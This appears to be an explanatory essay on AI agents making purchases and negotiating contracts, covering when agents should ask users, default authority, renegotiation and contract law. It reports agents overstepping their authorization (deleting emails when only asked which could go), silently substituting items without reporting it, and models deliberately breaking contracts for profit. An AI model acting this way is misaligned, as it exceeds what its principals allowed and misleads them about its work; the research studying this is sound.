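In the first, a user wanted the ribeye steak from their last Costco order, but it was out of stock. The agent kept trying, ran ten different searches, and reached its 50-step limit with an empty cart. The user would have accepted a New York strip from another store.

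In the second, the agent was replacing a cream-coloured tumbler, couldn't get that colour, and bought a rose one without asking. The user would have accepted black. The agent's final report didn't mention the change.

In the third, the agent skipped an item in a grocery order, a dish the user bought every week, although the user would have been happy with grilled chicken strips instead. One question to the user would have prevented each of these failures. The silent substitution is the worst of the three for a firm buying laptops, because nobody looks for a mistake in an order that seems complete.

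Agents also do things nobody asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark built from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some. Four models worked on 286 such tasks in three harnesses and overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because the tasks are based on known failures.

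Neither harmful consequences nor more reasoning made much difference to how often agents overstepped. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions planted in their materials. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after controlling for the model, the harness and the type of task. However, more careful agents may both ask more and overstep less, in which case forcing a careless agent to ask would help less than these figures suggest.

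### Too many questions

One remedy is to make the agent ask all its questions at the start. When Ning and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5, the share of details known only to the user that it asked for rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But it asked almost six times as many questions, and more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Asking at the start also can't reveal later changes, such as a hiring freeze the next day.

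Users don't seem to mind an unnecessary question much. The experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues rated needless interruptions 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, one of the lowest ratings for any failure. They rated failing to ask as both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds of failure, users generally thought they would be less likely to notice the ones they considered more serious. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, but the pattern makes sense because users see every needless question but may never find out that the agent should have asked one.

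The greater harm from needless questions is that people stop reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research that found few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful with AI agents over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

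Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

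Asking a question that the user doesn't read can be worse than not asking. In the earlier calculation, with a 70% chance that the user wants the order, asking cost $300 and prevented an average loss of $900. If the user approves without reading, asking still costs $300 but prevents no loss. With these figures, the agent should ask only if there is more than a one in three chance that the user will read the message properly.

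Automatic approvals also mislead an agent that learns from them. A user who has approved 19 of the last 20 price rises may be happy to pay more, or may have read only the first two messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that mistakes such approvals for trust will ask less often and spend more while nobody is checking its decisions.

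*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents relied heavily on asking the user, which risks fatigue and overly broad permissions. Often the only alternative was to let another AI model review the actions, which gave the user little or no control.

An agent can ask less often without the user losing control. It can work in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of prompts from its coding agent by 84%. Sandboxing suits code better than purchases, since a supplier's order page is outside any sandbox. An agent can also ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, but the approval goes out of date if the facts behind the plan change. For the laptops,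 the most useful measures are probably a written price limit, a daily summary for matters that can wait, and a separate message for any decision with a deadline. The user may well miss the message about the freeze if it is ninth in a list of delivery updates.

### When the user doesn't answer

These benchmarks offer little guidance on what an agent should do when the user is unavailable, perhaps on a plane, ill or asleep. In the benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues and by Ning and colleagues, simulated users reply whenever the agent contacts them. AM-Bench only records what an agent does after a question that nobody answers.

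*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond. This is right for anything the agent has no authority to do, such as buying the nine extra laptops, because silence isn't consent. An agent can't gain authority by writing "I'll buy 40 unless you object", since the user may not have seen the message. If the agent already has authority and asked only to be careful, it can act on its own estimate of what the user wants.

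While the agent waits for an answer, it can take steps that keep the user's options open and are easy to undo. It can ask the supplier to hold the stock, save the quote, fill in the order form without submitting it, or make a booking with free cancellation. A good holding step costs nothing and expires by itself, so forgetting it does no harm. If the supplier wants a non-refundable $200 deposit to hold the laptops, the agent needs authority to spend the user's money. A booking with free cancellation also needs a reminder, because the user will have to pay if nobody cancels it in time.

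The earlier the agent asks, the more likely the user is to reply in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each working hour that the user sees the message and replies. If the agent writes at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, nine working hours of a nine-to-five day remain before 11 a.m. on Thursday, and the chance of no answer is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If it waits until 9 a.m. on Thursday, the chance is 64%. The agent can also send one reminder through another channel, such as a text message, or write to a deputy. The user should name the deputy in advance, or the agent will have to guess who else may spend the firm's money.

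The best protection is a default that the user agreed to beforehand. On Monday the user could have written, "If I don't answer by 11 a.m. on Thursday, buy one laptop for each new person in the hiring plan, up to 40, at no more than $1,100 each." The agent would then have had the authority to buy 31 laptops while the user was flying. The firm would also need a way to pay that doesn't fix the quantity in advance, such as an invoice.

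The default should avoid whichever mistake would be harder to repair, so it should be to buy the laptops if spares can be returned cheaply and to wait if they can't. A user who can't decide on Monday can at least make the smallest useful step the default, such as buying laptops only for the people who start next week.

### Emergencies

When waiting would cause serious harm and nobody has agreed on a default, the law gives human agents some extra authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the predecessor of the 2006 version, limits this authority to unforeseen situations that the agent's instructions don't cover and in which it is impracticable to reach the principal. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its care, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

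English courts have a similar doctrine, called agency of necessity, and apply it strictly. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a railway company stabled a horse that nobody had collected from the station, and the owner had to pay the bill. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes that was starting to spoil. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm couldn't reach a customer in occupied Romania during the First World War and sold the furs it was keeping for him. The court decided that the sale wasn't necessary because the firm could have stored the furs.

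By this standard, a price rise due at noon on Thursday isn't an emergency. The firm would pay more or wait longer, but it wouldn't lose anything it had put in the agent's care. But if the laptops were already on a van on Friday morning, the office had flooded overnight and the user wasn't answering, the agent could pay a modest fee to redirect the delivery to a locked warehouse. It couldn't sell the laptops, because storing them would be enough to protect them.

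An AI agent should be slower than a person to conclude that it faces an emergency, because a supplier, or a stranger who has planted text on a web page, can easily invent one. Before it acts, the agent should seek confirmation from a second source, such as the building manager. A firm that expects problems can also say in the instruction what the agent may do about them, for example "If delivery to the office is impossible, send everything to the warehouse, at a cost of up to $300."

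## Renegotiating with the other party

Suppose instead that the firm still needs 40 laptops, and on Tuesday the agent signed a contract to buy them at $1,000 each for delivery on Friday. On Wednesday the supplier asks for $1,080 each. The firm doesn't owe the extra $3,200, but the supplier still has the laptops, so the agent has to decide how to respond.

### When both sides can gain

Whether a higher price could help the firm depends on what the supplier will do if the agent refuses. If the supplier would deliver at $1,000 anyway, agreeing to $1,080 gives away $3,200.

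But suppose the supplier's own source fails to deliver, and replacement laptops cost it $1,060 each. It would lose $2,400 by delivering at the agreed price of $1,000, so it may prefer to cancel and argue about compensation later. If nobody else can deliver by Friday, and a laptop that arrives by then is worth $1,125 to the firm, each sale still creates $65 of value. At a price of $1,080, the supplier gets $20 of that and the firm gets $45. Leaving compensation aside, both do better than if the supplier cancelled, although the firm does worse than it would have at $1,000.

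The two sides can also gain by changing terms besides the price. Suppose the supplier would save $60 a laptop by using slower freight that arrives on Monday, and the wait would cost the firm $20 a laptop. If they agree on Monday delivery at $960, each side is $20 a laptop better off than under Tuesday's contract. Either side can refuse and keep the original deal, so neither needs to threaten the other to reach an agreement.

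The agent can't easily tell whether a supplier's request for more money reflects a real problem, because the supplier knows its own costs and has a reason to exaggerate them. The agent can ask for evidence, such as an invoice for the replacement laptops, and check whether other sellers have raised their prices too.

### Hold-up

The supplier might also ask for $1,080 when its costs haven't changed. On Monday the firm could have bought from a rival at $1,050. By Wednesday the rival has sold its stock, so the firm can't buy elsewhere before Friday, and a lawsuit over $3,200 would hardly be worth the trouble.

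Economists use the term hold-up for a related problem, in which one side renegotiates to take part of the value that the other side's earlier spending created. Expecting hold-up can do harm even if nobody reopens a deal. Suppose that on Tuesday the firm could pay a technician $3,000 to prepare software and docking stations that work only with this model, which would make the order worth $5,000 more to the firm. If the $1,000 price is sure to hold, the firm gains $2,000. If the supplier can reopen the price once the technician has finished, and the two sides split the extra $5,000 evenly, the firm gets $2,500 and loses $500 on the work. A firm that foresees this won't hire the technician, and the two sides together miss out on a $2,000 gain.

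The risk is greater when a firm can't move what it has built, such as a power station next to a coal mine. One remedy, which the economist Oliver Hart discusses, is for one firm to own both and so have residual control. A firm that needs 40 laptops won't buy the supplier, so it has to rely on the contract and on the supplier's wish for more orders.

### What each side feels entitled to

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. People compare what they get with the other outcomes the contract allowed. Those who feel shortchanged then perform worse in ways the contract can't control, which Hart and Moore call shading.

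Suppose Tuesday's contract had let the firm choose a price between $1,000 and $1,100 once the supplier's costs were known. The supplier will hope for $1,100 and the firm for $1,000. If the firm pays $1,030, the supplier may feel shortchanged by $70 on every laptop. It still has to deliver, but it can pack the laptops carelessly or take a week to answer a question about the warranty. The supplier would have earned less under a fixed price of $1,000, but it wouldn't have expected more.

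A flexible contract therefore lets the two sides adapt to events but causes more shading than a rigid one, which can leave them with a price that no longer works. The theory assumes that several sellers competed for the contract, because people tend to accept a price that competition has set.

### Testing fixed and flexible prices

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) tested the theory in an experiment with 136 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, a computer randomly grouped two buyers with two sellers. Each buyer wanted one unit of a good and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. Making the good cost the seller 20 points with probability 0.8 and 80 points otherwise, and both sides learned the cost only after they had a contract.

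The buyer first chose the type of contract. For a fixed price, bidding in an auction started at 35 points and rose until a seller accepted. For a price range, the same kind of auction set only the lowest price, and the buyer could later choose any price from that minimum up to 140. A fixed price could never exceed 75, so if costs were high the two sides didn't trade, and each got 10 points.

The seller chose the quality after learning the price. The good was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more to supply, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, buyers should always pick the price range, which would earn them an average of 93 points instead of the 86 from a fixed price.

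| | Fixed price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Low quality when costs were low | 6% | 25% |
| Low quality when costs were high | No trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

When costs were low, buyers with a price range paid about 10 points more than buyers with a fixed price and still got low quality four times as often. Sellers with a fixed price earned less but rarely retaliated. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this, because it would lead sellers to retaliate more under the fixed price.

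Fehr and colleagues explain the seller's choice with a reference price r, the price the seller feels entitled to. Each point by which the actual price falls short causes the seller a grievance worth θ points, which the seller can relieve by lowering quality at a cost of 5 points. The seller therefore lowers quality when the price is below r − 5/θ. With θ = 0.5, a seller who feels entitled to 60 lowers quality at any price below 50. Under a fixed price, r equals that price, so the seller has no grievance. Of the 68 sellers, 51 never lowered quality under a fixed price, though 27 of those 51 never lowered it under a price range either.

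Buyers chose the fixed price only half the time, even though it earned them more. About half of them said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to risk getting just 10 points. The fixed price's advantage also depends on costs usually being low. If people had behaved the same way at other odds, the price range would have earned buyers more once the chance of high costs passed about 48%.

### Informal promises and revised contracts

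Real buyers also make informal promises and change contracts after signing them. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested each separately.

In one version, a buyer who chose a price range could attach a non-binding message about what they planned to pay if costs were low and if costs were high. When costs were low, sellers lowered the quality in 12% of the price-range contracts, compared with 23% when buyers couldn't send messages. Buyers still earned slightly more with a fixed price than with a price range (81.8 points against 77.8), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sellers lowered quality much more often when a buyer promised a high price and then paid a low one.

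In the other version, the buyer could replace the contract after learning the seller's costs, and the seller had no veto. When costs were high, buyers with a fixed-price contract raised the price 80% of the time so the trade could go ahead. Sellers lowered quality in 15% of these cases, about as often as under a price range. When costs were low, a few buyers replaced the contract to pay less than they had agreed. Sellers then lowered quality in 52% of the fixed-price contracts and 55% of the price-range contracts. If the buyer kept to a low fixed price, sellers rarely lowered quality, although they knew the buyer could have raised the price.

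Buyers earned an average of 85.4 points with a fixed price they could revise and 80.8 with a price range. In standard theory, the parties do best if they write every useful revision into the contract and then rule out further changes. Fehr and colleagues point out that few firms seem to try to make renegotiation difficult. Their results suggest that one reason is that a price range that allows for high costs also raises the seller's hopes when costs are low.

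For a single purchase, this favours collecting several quotes, signing at one price and changing it only if something really goes wrong. An index formula like the one in the firm's March agreement should cause less resentment than a price range, because neither side chooses the result.

Only buyers could revise the contract in this experiment, but the laptop supplier is a seller asking for more. Fehr and colleagues describe a closer experiment by Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt, in which a buyer may need a different delivery time and the seller can ask for a markup in return. Sellers asked for much lower markups when the two sides had signed a contract than when the researchers had imposed the same starting positions on them. Buyers were also more likely to reject a given markup when there was a contract. So the supplier's request for $1,080 will probably annoy the user more on Wednesday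 than a quote of $1,080 would have on Monday.

### What changes cost on highway contracts

Even a change that both sides want takes time and money. The published version of *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting highway paving contracts in California cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid. The 2006 working paper put the average at about 10%. These figures include haggling, disputes and the disruption of rescheduling crews and suppliers, but not the labour and materials for the extra work itself.

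No accounts list these costs, so the researchers had to infer them from bids. California's transport department estimates how much of each item a job needs, such as 25,000 tons of asphalt. Contractors bid a price per unit, and the lowest total wins. The department then pays for the quantities the contractor actually uses, with adjustments for changes to the design and deductions for late or poor work. The final payment averaged 4.8% more than the winning bid.

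Bids can reveal the hidden costs. Suppose contractors expect changes to a job to bring in $100,000 of extra payments for work that costs them $80,000. If the changes caused no other trouble, competition should push their bids about $20,000 below those for a similar job without changes. If the bids are instead $30,000 higher, contractors must expect disruption and haggling to cost them about $50,000.

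Bajari and colleagues did this with a statistical model that also estimated the contractors' profit margins, which were much smaller than the adaptation costs. Some jobs may be difficult in ways that the records don't show, which could lead to both high bids and many changes, so the researchers used differences in the changes that came from outside the job. The model assumes that contractors can predict the final quantities better than the department can.

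Contractors can use such predictions to their advantage. In one of the paper's examples, a contractor bids $25 a ton for 25,000 tons of asphalt and $9 a square yard for 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. If they expect the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk, they can bid $26.60 and $5 instead. The total bid stays the same, but the final payment rises by $20,000 if they are right. The department can reject bids that look too lopsided, and it can renegotiate the price of an item that runs more than 25% over the estimate. A laptop supplier could similarly quote a low price for the laptops and a high one for changes to the order, so the agent should compare both prices.

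At the highway rates, adapting a $40,000 laptop order would cost between $3,000 and $5,600. The cost should be far lower, because a price change doesn't leave workers idle, as a change to roadwork can. An AI agent may also negotiate at a lower cost than a person, but it can't do much to reduce the cost of rescheduling a delivery.

### Paying to withdraw

Instead of reopening the price later, the two sides can agree when they sign on a penalty that either can pay the other to withdraw. Sandholm and Lesser first proposed such contracts for software agents in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) and analysed them further in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001).

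If either party can leave a contract by paying a penalty, the contract doesn't need a term for every event that might make one of them want to leave. The parties also don't have to prove that an event happened, which matters when only one side can observe it and would gain by lying. The size of the penalty determines how strong the commitment is, from none when the penalty is zero to binding in practice when it is very high.

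In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a buyer needs a job done, a seller can do it, and each is waiting for an offer from someone else. The buyer's other offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the seller's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 110. By waiting, the buyer can expect to pay 50 and the seller can expect to earn 55, so no binding price suits them both.

Now suppose they sign at 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, and the seller has to decide first. The buyer will withdraw if the other price is below 22.5, since 22.5 plus the penalty is 52.5. This has a 22.5% chance of happening. It might seem that the seller should withdraw for any offer above 72.5. But a seller who stays may receive 30 from the buyer and still be free to take the other offer. The seller therefore withdraws only if the other offer, b, is high enough that

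b − 20 > 0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which means above about 87.

On average, the buyer now pays 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller gets 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because each can take an unusually good offer elsewhere while the other receives some compensation. But the seller can waste a good offer by waiting for the buyer to pay to leave. A seller with an offer of 80 would get 60 by withdrawing, after the penalty, and only 52.5 by doing the job, yet stays and usually misses the better offer. The result assumes that both sides know the odds of each outside offer and care only about their average payoff.

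For the laptops, the contract might let the supplier withdraw by paying the firm $50 a laptop. If another customer offers $1,080 a laptop, the supplier can pay the firm $2,000 and still make $1,200 more than it would by selling to the firm. The firm can then buy from the rival at $1,050, and the $2,000 brings its total cost back to the planned $40,000, so it has no reason to give in if the supplier demands $1,080. The $50 is enough only if the rival still has laptops to deliver by Friday.

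### Whether AI agents keep their contracts

*ContractSim* (August 2026) tests how AI agents write contracts and whether they keep them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language. The contract runs for 11 weeks, with alternating payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, food spoils and some supplies never arrive. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

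The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included terms for events such as a delivery shortfall. In 15.1% of cases, at least one side would have been better off with no contract. The agents did well when nothing was uncertain, but in one of the most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides on average. When the agents were told to include terms for events such as shortfalls, they did, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

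Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents keep their promises by giving them ready-made contracts and pairing them with a simple program that kept to the contract unless the other side broke it. The table shows how the models and the same program performed as suppliers.

| Supplier | Broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
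| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| The program | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 10% to 12% more than the program did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash broke some contracts and still earned less. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. This earned it about 6% more than the program did. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped.

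The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches. A more likely cause is that the researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers forbade agents to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same party again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Profits also fell, and suppliers' profits fell well below the program's. A user who wants an agent to keep the firm's promises should therefore say so, and accept that keeping them will sometimes cost money.

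*ContractSim* doesn't allow renegotiation after signing, so an agent that faced a loss could only accept it or break the contract. Some of these agents might have asked for new terms if they could. All three models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026.

### Resentment when software is involved

The experiments on shading tested people dealing with people. If an AI agent buys from a human supplier, the supplier's staff can still feel cheated and pack the laptops badly, but they may blame the firm less. Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Coffman in which one player could either divide some money with a second player or sell the right to do so to a third. The second player punished the first less for the same division if the third had made it. An AI agent might likewise shield the firm, although a supplier could also see the agent as the firm's tool and blame the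 firm in full.

People also resent a bad outcome less when nobody chose it. In another experiment that Fehr and colleagues describe, one player proposed how to split 10 points and the other could reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Players rejected an offer of 2 points about 44% of the time if the proposer could have offered an equal split, but only 18% of the time if the proposer had no choice. So an agent that can't go above a limit may cause less offence by saying so. It shouldn't claim to have no choice when it has one, because a supplier who finds out will have a real grievance.

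If software also runs the supplier's side, there may be nobody to feel shortchanged. The suppliers in *ContractSim* seem to have broken contracts because of costs, and the test doesn't show whether a model would, like the students, pay to punish a buyer who treated it badly. A model trained on human writing might imitate that behaviour, but neither Fehr and colleagues nor Sajja and colleagues tested this. But even if two AI agents make the deal, people will probably still pack the laptops and handle the repairs.

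With a software supplier, the firm should probably worry less about resentment and more about calculated breach. It can hold back part of the price until it has inspected the laptops. The supplier has reason to worry that the firm will then withhold the last payment, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did, so a third party may need to hold the money.

### When the agent may reopen terms

Before signing, an agent can bargain freely within its instructions, because the firm has no agreed terms to lose. After signing, any change to the terms gives something up, and asking for one can invite demands in return. The user's instruction, "Up to $1,100 each, all in, go ahead", doesn't authorise the agent to accept $1,080 now. The user wrote it so that the agent could get the laptops, and the firm already has a right to them at $1,000.

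| Step after signing | Ask the user first? |
|---|---|
| Ask the supplier for its reasons and evidence | No |
| Check whether a rival has stock | No |
| Accept delivery on Thursday at the same price | No, if someone can receive the laptops |
| Ask what discount the supplier would give for Monday delivery | No, if the agent says that the user would have to approve it |
| Agree to Monday delivery at $960 | Yes, because the user set Friday as the deadline |
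| Ask for a lower price because a rival has cut its own | Yes |
| Agree to $1,080, or threaten to cancel | Yes |

The agent can take the first four steps alone because they leave the contract at least as good as it was. Asking for a lower price needs the user's approval, even though the supplier can refuse. The request resembles the price cuts that made more than half the sellers lower their quality, and only the user can decide whether the saving is worth the damage to the relationship.

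On Wednesday, the agent can tell the supplier that Tuesday's contract still stands, ask for the invoice and say that it has passed on the request for a higher price. It should send the user that request along with what it has learned about the supplier's costs and the rival's stock. If the supplier demands an answer by noon and the user is on a plane, the agent still can't agree to the higher price, but it can look for a rival that will reserve 40 laptops with free cancellation.

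A user who expects to be unreachable can give the agent more authority in advance: "If the supplier shows that its costs have risen, and nobody else can deliver by Friday, you may agree to up to $1,080." The agent shouldn't reveal this limit to the supplier.

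## Who bears the loss when the instruction was silent

If the agent won't pay $1,080 and the supplier won't deliver at $1,000, the two sides may dispute who bears the $3,200. Tuesday's contract sets a price but doesn't cover what happens if laptops become more expensive. Courts have decided many such disputes, and in the United States they usually hold both sides to the price.

### Rising costs under a fixed price

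A seller who agrees to a fixed price normally takes the risk that costs will rise. The main exception in US sales law is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. New York's version, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, excuses a seller who delivers late or not at all if an event has made performance impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that the event wouldn't happen. Walt points out in *Expectations, Loss Distribution and Commercial Impracticability* that the statute doesn't define "impracticable" or "basic assumption". According to an official comment, a war or crop failure that causes a severe shortage may excuse the seller, but an ordinary rise in market prices doesn't.

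In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980), usually called *ALCOA v. Essex*, a federal court reviewed several earlier claims by sellers, all of whom had lost.

| Case | What went wrong | Effect on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| *Transatlantic v. United States* (1966) | The Suez Canal closed, so a ship had to go around Africa | $44,000 of extra costs on a $306,000 contract |
| *Maple Farms v. City School District* (1974) | Raw milk rose 23% in six months | Costs 10.4% above the contract price |
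| *Publicker v. Union Carbide* (1975) | Raw materials for ethanol soared | Costs up 75%, to 40% above the highest price allowed |
| *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975) | Imported oil soared | Gulf couldn't prove a loss |

The *Publicker* court knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100% had excused a seller. If the laptop supplier has to pay $1,060 each for machines it sold at $1,000 each, its costs are 6% above the price, so it has a weaker case than the milk seller. If the supplier refuses to deliver and the firm buys from a rival at $1,050 each, the firm can claim the $2,000 difference.

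Gulf lost partly because its cost figures included profits made by other parts of the company, so the court couldn't tell whether Gulf was losing money on the contract. Ashworth's guide to construction claims, *The Price is Right… Until it Isn't*, says that a claimant typically has to show that the event caused the loss, that the event was outside their control and that they took reasonable steps to limit the damage. They should also compare what they paid with what they would have paid without the event. For the laptops, the supplier would need its invoice for the replacements and the earlier quote from the source that failed.

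The supplier may do better by persuading the firm to accept a higher price. Under section 2-209 of the Code, an agreed change to a sales contract can bind both sides even if one gets nothing for it. But both sides must act in good faith, and an official comment rules out extorting a change without a legitimate commercial reason. A supplier that actually pays $1,060 has such a reason, while one that raised the price because it noticed the firm's deadline does not, though the firm may find the supplier's motive hard to prove.

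Buyers also have to honor contracts that turn out badly for them. In *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co* (1986), an electric utility had agreed to buy coal for 20 years and then found that it could get electricity more cheaply elsewhere. The appeals court held it to the contract. The resulting judgment was $181 million, according to a later decision, *Northern Ind. Public Serv. v. Colo. Westmoreland, Inc* (1987). By the same rule, a firm that orders 40 laptops and then finds it needs only 31 owes for all 40, unless the contract lets it return some.

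### How often courts excuse a party

*An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) looks at New York law, which businesses often choose for their contracts. The leading case is *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987). A company had leased an empty supermarket for a roller-skating rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. A crisis in the insurance market then left it unable to buy more than $500,000. The court refused to excuse the company because it could have foreseen the problem and provided for it in the lease.

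Johnston found 195 New York cases that cite or discuss *Kel Kim*, and only one of them excused a party. In that case, performing the contract would have violated a court order barring contact between two people, so the excuse had nothing to do with costs. A case can cite *Kel Kim* without anyone asking to be excused, so the success rate may be higher than 1 in 195, but it is still very low.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many shops and restaurants argued that lockdowns excused them from paying rent. They almost always lost unless their lease had a force majeure clause, a term that excuses a party after certain events outside its control. To be useful, such a clause has to name both the event and the duty it suspends. Gap's lease on two New York stores listed government emergency controls as a force majeure event, but reduced the rent only after physical damage such as a fire, so Gap still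 owed the rent.

Import tariffs now raise the same problem. Morgan Lewis' *Tariff-Related Commercial Litigation* (2025) warns that companies' agreements may leave unclear who bears the cost. A sentence in the laptop contract could settle it: "If a new tariff raises the supplier's costs, the supplier may add half of the increase to the price, but must still deliver by Friday."

Johnston thinks courts are right to be strict. People sign fixed-price contracts to avoid market risk, and a contract that lapses whenever the market moves gives them little protection. If courts rarely excuse anyone, a party that wants an excuse has to negotiate it before signing and accept a worse price in return. The other side then knows how far it can rely on the deal.

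The best-known alternative comes from Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, who proposed in 1977 that the loss should fall on whichever side could have prevented or insured against it more cheaply. The test is hard to apply, though attractive in theory, because a judge would have to work out what each side knew, controlled and could have insured. According to Johnston, no court has applied it. Firms don't seem to want it either. In *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, Benoliel (2020) examined 1,926 contracts that companies had disclosed to US regulators and found that most parties chose not to adopt the test.

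Standard building contracts are also mostly strict. *Price Escalation in Construction Projects* (2024) compared American, British and international forms and reviewed court cases about rising prices. The forms usually fix the price, often with an exception for changes in legislation. Some let the parties add a price-adjustment clause when they sign. Courts typically gave relief only when economic conditions were both unforeseen and severe.

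These findings come from disputes that reached a judge, which are a poor sample of all disputes. During the pandemic, tenants were losing in court, but many got lower rents by asking. Johnston cites one property adviser that renegotiated 9,550 leases in 2020, saving its clients $1.7 billion, and an estimate that as many as half of retailers may have received reductions. Landlords agreed because an empty shop earned them nothing. The court record is therefore good evidence of what a supplier can demand by right, but weak evidence of what it will get by asking.

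### ALCOA v. Essex

In 1967 ALCOA, an aluminium producer, agreed to turn Essex's alumina into molten aluminium at a plant in Indiana. The contract ran until the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. The starting price was 15 cents a pound. Of this, 4 cents was fixed, 5 cents followed an index of construction costs, 3 cents followed wages at the plant, and 3 cents followed a national index of wholesale prices for industrial goods. The last 3 cents was meant to cover ALCOA's costs other than labour.

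Both companies had checked the wholesale index's past behaviour, and ALCOA had hired the economist Alan Greenspan to help design the formula. ALCOA hoped to earn about 4 cents a pound, and both sides expected its profit to stay between 1 and 7 cents. From 1973, higher oil prices and the cost of pollution controls made electricity, ALCOA's main cost apart from labour, much more expensive.

| Year | Wholesale index (1967 = 100) | ALCOA's non-labour costs (1967 = 100) | ALCOA's profit per pound |
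|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 110.5 | 5.8 cents |
| 1971 | 114.1 | 131.8 | 5.4 cents |
| 1974 | 153.8 | 227.1 | 2.1 cents |
| 1976 | 182.4 | 352.6 | −0.3 cents |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 574.2 | −10.5 cents |

By 1978 the index had raised the 3-cent component to about 6.3 cents, while the costs it was meant to cover had reached 22.7 cents. A temporary surcharge reduced ALCOA's losses. Meanwhile, the market price of aluminium had risen so much that Essex was reselling some of the metal at a profit of about 37 cents a pound.

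ALCOA asked the court to change the price. Essex replied that the contract capped the price at 65% of a published market price to protect Essex, but set no floor to protect ALCOA. Essex argued that a company that negotiates one limit and leaves out the other has accepted the risk on the side without a limit.

Judge Hubert Teitelbaum disagreed. He thought the parties had accepted uncertainty only within a range. ALCOA had to accept a profit of 1 cent a pound, but neither side had agreed to a loss of 10 cents, because both had thought it too unlikely to write a floor into the contract. His reasoning is close to the test for an accepted risk, which covers events of a certain kind and rough size. ALCOA was still $9 million ahead on the whole contract, but the judge expected it to lose more than $60 million by the end.

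Cancelling the contract would have let ALCOA sell at the high market price and left Essex without its supply, so the judge wrote a new formula instead:

price = min{ ceiling, max{ original formula, ALCOA's cost + 1 cent } }.

Suppose the original formula gives 25 cents, ALCOA's cost is 35 cents and the ceiling is 40 cents. Essex then pays 36 cents. If the cost rises to 44 cents, Essex pays 40 and ALCOA loses 4 cents a pound.

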